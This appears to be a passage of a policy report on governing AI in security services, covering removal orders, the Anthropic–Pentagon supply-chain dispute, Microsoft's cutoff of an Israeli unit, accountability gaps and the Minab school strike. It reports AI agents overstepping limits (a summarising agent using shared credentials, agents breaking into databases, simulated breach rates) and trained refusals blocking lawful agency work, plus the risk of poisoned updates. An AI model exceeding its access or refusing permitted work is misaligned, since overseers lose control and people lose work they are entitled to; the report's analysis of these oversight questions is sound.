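Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal can cancel warrants, order an agency to destroy records and award compensation, but only if someone brings a case. Either side can seek permission to appeal on a point of law. In 2015 the tribunal ordered GCHQ to destroy parts of two documents that contained a man's confidential communications with his lawyers. In the MI5 case, it refused to cancel the warrants or order destruction. Its judgment came almost four years after MI5 told the commissioner about the problem.

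The amount of material probably explains much of the difference. An agency can find and destroy two documents without disturbing anything else, whereas MI5's unlawful data was mixed with material it still needed. A model trained on unlawful data would be more like the MI5 case. The tribunal might hesitate to order an agency to destroy a model that hundreds of analysts use if only 1% of its training data was unlawful. An agency can make such an order less disruptive by keeping a version trained before the unlawful data arrived.

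The Dutch regulator's power is better suited to a system that is still running, because the regulator can intervene before the agency depends on the results. The tribunal has the advantage of hearing from someone other than the agency. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can act sooner than the tribunal by making it clear that judges will refuse new warrants, as happened with MI5. This puts heavy pressure on an agency but does not remove a tool it can use without a warrant.

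In France, the CNCTR can recommend that a service stop using a surveillance technique and destroy the results. If the Prime Minister does not follow the recommendation, the CNCTR can take the case to the Conseil d'État, which can cancel the authorisation and order the results destroyed. A surveillance measure can be stopped in this way, or by a binding decision of Germany's Independent Control Council, but neither would by itself withdraw a general-purpose translation or summarising tool that the service also uses elsewhere.

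### Kaspersky and removal by statute

American officials removed Kaspersky software from government computers on suspicion of a future danger, which makes the case a useful precedent. Kaspersky is a Russian company that makes antivirus programs, which need deep access to the computers they protect. The Department of Homeland Security feared that the Russian government could use this access to spy on American agencies. On 13 September 2017 it issued a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code defines as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect against a known or reasonably suspected threat.

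Civilian agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to write a plan for removing them. After 90 days, they had to start carrying out the plan unless the department told them otherwise. The department let Kaspersky object in writing during this period, and then confirmed the directive. The directive did not cover national security systems, which the law excluded, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

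Congress then passed a broader ban in a defence law, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017, the day the 90 days ended. From October 2018, the law barred the whole federal government from using Kaspersky's products and services, including products the company had helped develop. Only Congress can repeal the law, whereas another president could have withdrawn the directive.

Kaspersky challenged the directive and the statute in court and lost. In November 2018 a federal appeals court held that the statute was not an unconstitutional punishment of a named company, because Congress had the reasonable aim of protecting government networks. The court did not decide whether the directive was lawful, because cancelling it would not have lifted the statutory ban.

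The Kaspersky timetable is a poor model for an AI agent. Ninety days is reasonable for finding a commercial product with a known name on thousands of computers, but an agent that is opening databases needs to be restricted within minutes. Staff could also search for Kaspersky's programs by their labels, whereas an agent may have written tools with names nobody recognises. The sequence is still worth copying, because agencies had to find the product first and then plan its removal, with a deadline for each step.

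Congress used a similar method against the video app TikTok in December 2022, when it passed a law giving OMB 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the app from their devices. The law allowed for national security exceptions. A comparable law on AI would also need exceptions, for instance to let a testing laboratory keep a dangerous agent to study it.

Lawmakers can also end a system's funding. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. The same law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that parts of the programme had moved to an intelligence research office under new names. A funding ban on AI should therefore define the banned system by what it does, because an agency could otherwise keep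 the function by renaming the project.

The executive branch has a milder version of this power. Most of OMB's cybersecurity authority does not extend to national security systems, but the U.S. Code preserves its power to enforce security requirements there. It can do this through budget measures, such as restricting a system's funding. This could help if an agency ignored a directive, although a system the agency has already paid for can keep running for some time without new funds.

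### Taking the system out of service

The agency's staff do the technical work of carrying out an order to remove an AI agent. They should first block the agent's accounts and network connections and stop its scheduled jobs. If they delete the program first, a backup process might restore it, and any open account would still work. Switching off the computer can destroy evidence held only in its short-term memory, so an engineer should copy that memory first if the agent can do no further harm.

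Closing the agent's own account may not be enough. The summarising agent had used a shared account, and may have stored its password in a note or tool. Staff would have to change every password and digital key that the agent could have read, and end any open login sessions. They should then watch for attempts to use the old passwords and keys. An attempt three weeks later would suggest that they had missed a stored copy.

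Staff need to preserve the model, notes, tools, instructions, permissions and logs. They should record a hash of each file and store the copies where neither the agent nor its managers can change them. Keeping these copies may conflict with a legal duty to destroy telephone records that the agent had copied, but destroying all the records might also destroy proof of the agency's own breach. A court or oversight body could resolve the conflict by letting investigators keep one sealed copy for a fixed time while the agency deletes the rest.

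Finding copies may be the slowest part of removing a system. They could be in backups, test laboratories, the supplier's cloud or another agency. The White House made this harder with NSPM-11, which ordered defence and intelligence officials to start exchanges for sharing AI models and data between agencies across separate secure networks. Sharing saves money, but each exchange should record who has taken a model and what they have built from it. Comparing hashes will find identical files but miss any copy that someone has retrained.

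An agency that removes an agent also has to replace its work. If the agent summarised 400 reports a day and a person needs 15 minutes for each, the office would need 100 extra hours of labour a day, or about 13 people. A manager without those people will ask for an exception or delay the removal. The agency can reduce this pressure by keeping a simpler version ready that has no memory, cannot write tools and can read only the reports an analyst selects. It should test this version regularly, since it may not work after a year without use.

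Urgent changes to a classified network can be disruptive. On 17 November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network failed after an attempt to patch serious software flaws. Some systems did not restart, and the agency told most staff to stay away, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. The NSA said that mission-critical capabilities kept working. Three days later, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network seemed to be working again. The outage did not involve removing an AI system, but it shows why an emergency order should, if possible, begin with a narrow restriction, such as closing one account. Staff can then test the full removal on a copy of the network.

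Someone outside the unit that ran the agent should confirm that it has been removed. NSPM-12 does not require this, so an agency could report that it had obeyed a directive after deleting only the copy it knew about. The person checking would need the list of known copies, the records of changed passwords and permission to search the network independently.

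## When the supplier can switch the system off

Security services buy many of their most advanced AI models from private companies, and some of those companies could stop a model from working, or from doing a particular job, without asking the government. How much of this power a supplier keeps after delivery depends mainly on whose computers the model runs on.

### How suppliers keep control after delivery

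A supplier has the most control when it hosts the model, because it can cut off a security service's access by closing the account. It cannot do this if the service runs its own copy of the weights on its own machines. Sometimes a cloud company runs a classified data centre for the government and the developer only delivers the model. The cloud company could then cut off access, but the developer could not.

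Updates also give the supplier control. On a hosted service, the supplier can replace a model overnight, and customers may notice only when the answers change. On a closed network, someone has to bring the new version in, so staff can test it first and refuse it. The supplier can still withhold the next version, and a model that isn't replaced soon becomes outdated.

Usage terms apply on any network, but a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses the model will not know if the customer breaks them. Classifiers and other monitoring programs can run on a closed network, but the supplier sees the results only if the customer shares them.

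Refusals are different because developers train them into the model. A model trained not to discuss dangerous viruses will refuse on a classified network just as it would on a public website. To remove the refusals, the service needs either a different version from the developer or the right and the skill to retrain the model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a model on classified networks. The model is Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users. Anthropic delivers it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask. Each new version is a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. A monitoring program gives each request a risk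 score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The usage policy limits use only by contract.

This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who has an obvious interest in it. But the Pentagon was well placed to contradict him and offered no evidence that he was wrong. On these facts, Anthropic could not switch the system off. Its remaining means of control were its contract terms, any refusals left in the model and the choice of what to deliver next.

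### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

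In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The Arms Control Association reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended and could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

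Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

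On 26 February Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. Read literally, the ban stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

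Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

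The telephone call is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. If a commander needs a company's consent during an operation, the company in practice has an approval role, even if it cannot stop the model. The argument about a shutdown is much weaker, and the government abandoned it. By the summer, its lawyers were arguing that live access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead deliver a "poisoned" update. Testing makes this less likely to succeed, though a test can miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Updates from any other AI supplier carry the same risk.

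The government's conduct also suggested it did not expect sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports the court cited, the NSA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Two exclusion laws and two court rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems because of a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

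Executive agencies across the government can exclude a company under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The section's definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that an excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

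Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also failed to explain which milder measures it had considered. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

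The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a post by the law firm Wiley, records the Justice Department's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

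The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition of supply chain risk turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the central holding was that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713, like section 3252, required malicious intent.

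The majority's reading is so broad that almost any commercial developer could now meet the definition, because almost all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The limits would have to come from the law's other conditions, such as whether exclusion is necessary and whether a milder measure would work.

Some of the evidence was also weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the district court said was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that trained refusals can unintentionally obstruct lawful government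 work.

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the rest of the federal government may still buy it. Lin's ruling against the section 3252 designation and the wider ban remains in effect.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government opposed the request because it saw no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge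 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

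### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Both cases were pending when President Trump signed the White House memorandum NSPM-11 in June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects the memorandum's rules on suppliers to the dispute. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that no company can make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises this as a ban on "kill switches".

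The rule covers what a supplier is able to do, as well as what it does. A contract can forbid a supplier to close an account, but the supplier can still close it and pay damages. To follow the rule strictly, a security service therefore has to run the model on machines the supplier does not control. Keeping a second supplier ready would limit the harm from a shutdown, but the first supplier could still cause one.

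Claude Gov would already have met most of this rule, because Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. The dispute was about contract terms and the company's intentions, which the rule hardly covers. It is also unclear whether a trained refusal counts as preventing use. Testers can find many refusals before they accept a model, so the government can know about and approve them. But when the model refuses an analyst's lawful request, the analyst still cannot use it for that request.

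To enforce the rule, NSPM-11 requires the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor. The agency can terminate for default, meaning the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

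One refusal to sign a contract would not normally amount to a repeated pattern, but the memorandum sets no minimum number of incidents and gives the company no hearing. The policies also prohibit unlawful surveillance, so a supplier that repeatedly helped an agency spy unlawfully could lose its contract too. This use of the clause is unlikely, because the agency that asked for the help might be the one that has to end the contract.

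Agency heads can grant waivers for up to one year if they need the supplier for purposes such as operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to inform Congress. It also does not address whether they can renew a waiver when it expires, which matters to any agency that cannot replace a model within a year.

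### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could switch its system off. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit kept much of the material in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered a review.

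On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled certain services, including some cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He did not name the unit. Microsoft's cyber security work for Israel continued.

Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the ministry's data. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft could therefore see which products the ministry used and how much, but it had promised not to look at what the ministry stored. It acknowledged that the Guardian had sources Microsoft could not have used.

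Microsoft acted 50 days after the report appeared. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. The shutdown ended Microsoft's help, but the unit kept the recordings. An agency that expects a supplier to object can prepare by keeping copies elsewhere.

### Should a company be able to refuse a lawful use?

The Pentagon argues that a company should not be able to block lawful uses of a model it has sold to the armed forces. Its first premise is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide which lawful military operations take place, and Amodei agrees with this. Its second is that a supplier who can block a lawful use makes part of that decision, although voters did not elect the supplier and cannot remove it. Its third is that an unexpected refusal can cost lives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute,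 a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The second premise depends on how the supplier blocks the use. If a company states a limit before the sale, officials can reject the offer and buy from someone else. They lose little choice when there are several good suppliers. A limit that emerges during an operation is far worse, because the commander has already made plans that depend on the model.

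In secret programmes, the agency's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, at least at first, and they can be wrong, as the NSA's were about its alert list. In practice, "any lawful use" can therefore mean any use the agency believes is lawful. If no court or inspector sees the programme, removing the company's limit leaves no outside check on the agency's judgement. That does not give the company the right to decide what is lawful instead.

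Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a refusal to buy. The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and chosen another supplier. The argument would support excluding the company from other firms' defence work only if its model would be dangerous there too.

The argument for letting suppliers keep some control is that agencies and their overseers can miss serious problems for years, as MI5 and its inspectors did. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and hears about faults from many of them. If it can also see how a security service uses the model, it may be the only outsider able to notice misuse or a fault. On this argument, the developer should be able to stop the use, which assumes that it will act on what it notices.

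A supplier cannot see how its system is used on a closed network. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests, and even Microsoft, which ran the computers itself, learned what a customer was storing only when journalists told it. A supplier that can see the use may still not act, because it may not want to lose a large contract. The former officials argue that the D.C. Circuit's ruling will make developers even more reluctant to set safeguards that the Pentagon dislikes.

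The premise about expertise is much stronger, but it applies better to faults than to misuse. Anthropic was well placed to judge whether Claude was reliable enough to select human targets, because it had trained and tested the model. It had less claim to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, although its warning that Claude might collect too much was also a judgement about the model. The official who approves a system should reply to the supplier's technical warnings, but the supplier's political views deserve the same hearing as anyone else's.

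### Reporting without a switch

A government could require suppliers to report problems without letting them disable the system. NSPM-11 would permit this, because it restricts a company's power to stop or change a system but not to observe it or warn officials.

A developer would not need access to secrets to report faults. Suppose a commercial customer discovers that a model sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates a particular dialect. The developer knows which other versions came from the same training, including one on a classified network. A contract could require it to tell the authorising official and the agency's inspector general within three days. The official could then test the classified version and restrict it if necessary. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread, so the contract should name the people who receive the report and provide a secure way to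 reach them.

Reports about misuse are harder to arrange, because somebody has to see how the service uses the model. The monitoring program on Claude Gov already records risk scores. An agency could send such scores to its inspector general, who would decide whether to investigate. A few of the supplier's engineers with security clearances could explain, on the agency's premises, what a high score means. Some agencies will object even to this, since a pattern of scores may reveal what an operation is about. They could have the inspector general's staff review the scores first and consult the supplier only about those the staff can't explain.

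Suppliers also need protection if they are to report honestly, because an agency could treat repeated warnings as the "pattern of conduct" for which NSPM-11 allows it to end a contract. Congress could prohibit this, and could penalise companies that hide faults to keep a sale. The incident repository in the Senate committee's defence bill would be a sensible place to keep suppliers' reports.

Reporting is too slow when an agent is breaking into a database, so the service itself must be able to stop the agent. Officials may also ignore a warning. The supplier could then refuse to sell the next version, but the model it had already delivered would keep running.

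## Who answers when a system exceeds its mandate

Removing a system prevents further harm, but someone still has to answer for the harm already done. In a security service, responsibility, answerability and liability often fall on different people. The person responsible for a system must ensure that it works and that staff use it lawfully. The person answerable for it must explain to a court, a committee or the public what it did. A person or state that is liable faces legal consequences, such as paying compensation or, for a person, going to prison.

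### A commander who cannot explain the system

NSPM-11 makes American commanders at every level responsible for following its rules on surveillance, privacy and bias, but it cannot give them the knowledge they would need to explain a failure.

Suppose a program ranks a building listed as a warehouse 14th of 200 targets, a commander approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic. The commander can tell an inquiry what she saw on the screen and how long she looked at it. But the ranking depended on a record that an analyst entered years ago, weights that the supplier trained, and a setting that a contractor changed last month. She would need at least three other people to help explain the ranking, and one of them may have left. The director of the NSA had the same difficulty in 2009, when he had to explain the agency's alert list to a court.

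A service could make it a rule to name an engineer and an analyst who can explain a system, and to check that the system's logs are complete, before a commander accepts responsibility for it. Otherwise the service may punish a commander for a fault she could not have found and leave the fault in place for her successor.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than missing records. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Together their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

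1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they could control it, or could foresee it and had a chance to prevent it.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it learns after its makers have finished their work, so it can act in ways that neither they nor its users could control or foresee.
3. The machine cannot bear the blame itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. Some of the harm that learning systems do is therefore nobody's fault.

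Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the air force that the aircraft could behave unexpectedly, and the commander did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

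A common answer is that the people who decided to deploy the system are to blame. They may not have foreseen the particular harm, but they often could have foreseen harm of that kind. For example, an official who knew that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 6.3% breach rate in AISI's simulated tests, and approved 1,000 similar runs without further safeguards, should expect about 63 breaches.

This reply works well against a careless official but less well against a careful one. If she tested the system thoroughly, limited its access and watched its logs, and it still did something nobody had thought possible, she took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. Blaming her for the deaths would be unfair. The same can happen when a well-maintained missile's guidance fails, so this part of the gap is not peculiar to AI. But it could happen more often with AI, because a system that changes itself can make a careful approval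 out of date within weeks. The official's defence then depends on whether she arranged for someone to watch for changes.

The state can be liable even if no individual deserves blame. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and agencies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An agency therefore could not avoid responsibility by showing that its AI agent had exceeded its mandate, because the agency's staff chose to run it.

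State liability also deals with knowledge scattered among many people. One analyst may know that a building has changed use, while the commander who orders the strike does not. Neither had all the relevant information, but both worked for the same state. A breach must still be proved, and some rules of war depend on what was feasible with the information available at the time. Taxpayers fund the compensation, so it gives the officials who caused the harm little reason to be more careful.

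### Duties to report a breach

Overseers can hold officials to account for a breach only if they learn about it. The US National Security Act requires the president to ensure that the congressional intelligence committees are told promptly about any illegal intelligence activity and any steps to correct it. Agencies must also tell the committees about significant intelligence failures. Executive Order 12333 sets a lower threshold, requiring agencies to report activities that they have reason to believe "may be unlawful", but these reports go to an oversight board within the executive branch that advises the president.

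The duty to tell Congress depends on someone deciding that an activity was illegal, and the agency's own lawyers usually make that decision first. The NSA's lawyers had cleared the alert list, so for more than two years they saw nothing to report. An AI agent can exceed its technical approval without breaking any law, for example by saving notes in the wrong folder. Congress might never learn of this, even if the same fault later let the agent reach restricted records.

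In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires public authorities to report "relevant errors" in surveillance to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. These are failures to comply with the Act of a kind described in its codes of practice. The codes normally allow ten working days from when the authority establishes that an error occurred. This starting point is weak because it depends on the authority recognising the error, and MI5 spent years describing unlawful data handling as a risk.

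The commissioner must tell the person affected if the error is serious and telling them is in the public interest. An error is serious only if it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. An error might well be serious if police arrested a man because a tool wrongly matched his phone number to a suspect's, but probably not if an agency only read someone's messages by mistake. The commissioner must also weigh the risk to national security. Anyone who receives a notice learns that they can go to a tribunal.

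### Obstacles in American courts

Anyone challenging secret surveillance in an American court must first show that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad. They argued that their communications were likely to be intercepted because they worked with people abroad. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four because the threatened harm was not "certainly impending".

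The majority held that the plaintiffs' claimed harm depended on too many uncertain steps. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use section 702 rather than another power, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting the contacts' messages, and collect the plaintiffs' own messages among them. The plaintiffs could not prove any of this because the targets were secret. The Court also held that they could not create a right to sue by spending money on precautions, such as flying abroad to meet a client.

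A leak soon helped other plaintiffs. In June 2013 newspapers published a secret order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' telephone records. The order was part of the bulk collection against which the NSA had run its alert list. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the programme affected it, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised the programme. A person whom an AI tool ranks as suspicious would need more detailed evidence, because proof that an agency held their data would not show how the tool used it.

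Proof that surveillance took place may not be enough either. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California said the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques to spy on them because of their religion. The informant had spoken publicly about his work, but the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The men argued that Congress had replaced the privilege in surveillance cases with a procedure in which a judge examines the evidence privately. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but left open whether the privilege required the lower courts to dismiss the claims.

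The US government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold an AI system's logs and test results, which a plaintiff would need to show why the system made a mistake. Judges should be wary of accepting such a claim without reading the material themselves. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold an accident report from the widows of three men killed in a bomber crash, though no judge had read it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

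Breaking a presidential AI policy does not normally give anyone a right to sue. Presidential memoranda usually end with a clause denying that they create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that a party can enforce against the government. A person harmed by an unmonitored model would therefore have to rely on a statute or the Constitution. This is one reason it matters whether Congress puts AI safeguards into law.

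Suing the supplier is also difficult. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can avoid liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to report faults. The other two conditions would be harder to apply to a trained model, because nobody specifies its weights in advance.

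### Britain's specialist tribunal

In Britain, people can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proof that anyone watched them. The tribunal can demand the agencies' documents and examine them in closed hearings, so secrecy does not automatically end a case.

When a complaint fails, the tribunal tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in their favour, which can mean either that there was no surveillance or that it was lawful. Complainants don't normally see the secret evidence, so they cannot point out a mistranslation or mistaken identity. An engineer working for the tribunal could look for such errors in an AI system's logs, but only if someone realised that AI had been used.

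The British tribunal is still better than an American court for people wrongly flagged by an intelligence tool, because it can investigate before they have evidence. It would do little for victims of a missile strike, because such strikes fall largely outside its remit.

### What is known about the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media put the total at 168 and that there is no final count.

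The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. Amnesty International concluded from footage and missile remnants that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, which only US forces used in the conflict. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. It believed the school was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound.

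The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The finding comes from independent experts rather than a court, and it does not bind the United States. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

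The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the destruction of an Iranian school. Officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that a military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). By 2018 the site had a football pitch, play markings and walls separating it from the base. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

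The UN mission described a different problem with the intelligence, reporting that the United States had relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, since a new report about a commander would have seemed more credible if the database already listed the building as military. But they would lead investigators to different people, and only the Pentagon's records can show which information prompted the strike.

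### Whether AI played a part

The officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, along with other possible targets, and that it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. The officials did not know why those staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

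Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had reported a different view in March. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes. His report fits the later account of how the school was misclassified, but it does not rule out that AI moved the site up the list, or that staff checked it less carefully because they trusted the software.

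Investigators have not publicly established that AI played any part in the Minab school strike. At most, the evidence shows that officials familiar with an unreleased inquiry believe overreliance on AI contributed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decision on what to strike.

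Even the supplier of one of the models may be unable to explain the model's role in a strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. This is consistent with the evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit that the company cannot see what military users ask Claude.

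If the officials' account is right, Maven may not have exceeded its mandate. Its mandate was to recommend targets from an approved database, and a wrong recommendation based on a wrong record would be an error within that mandate. The people who ordered the strike could still have broken the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

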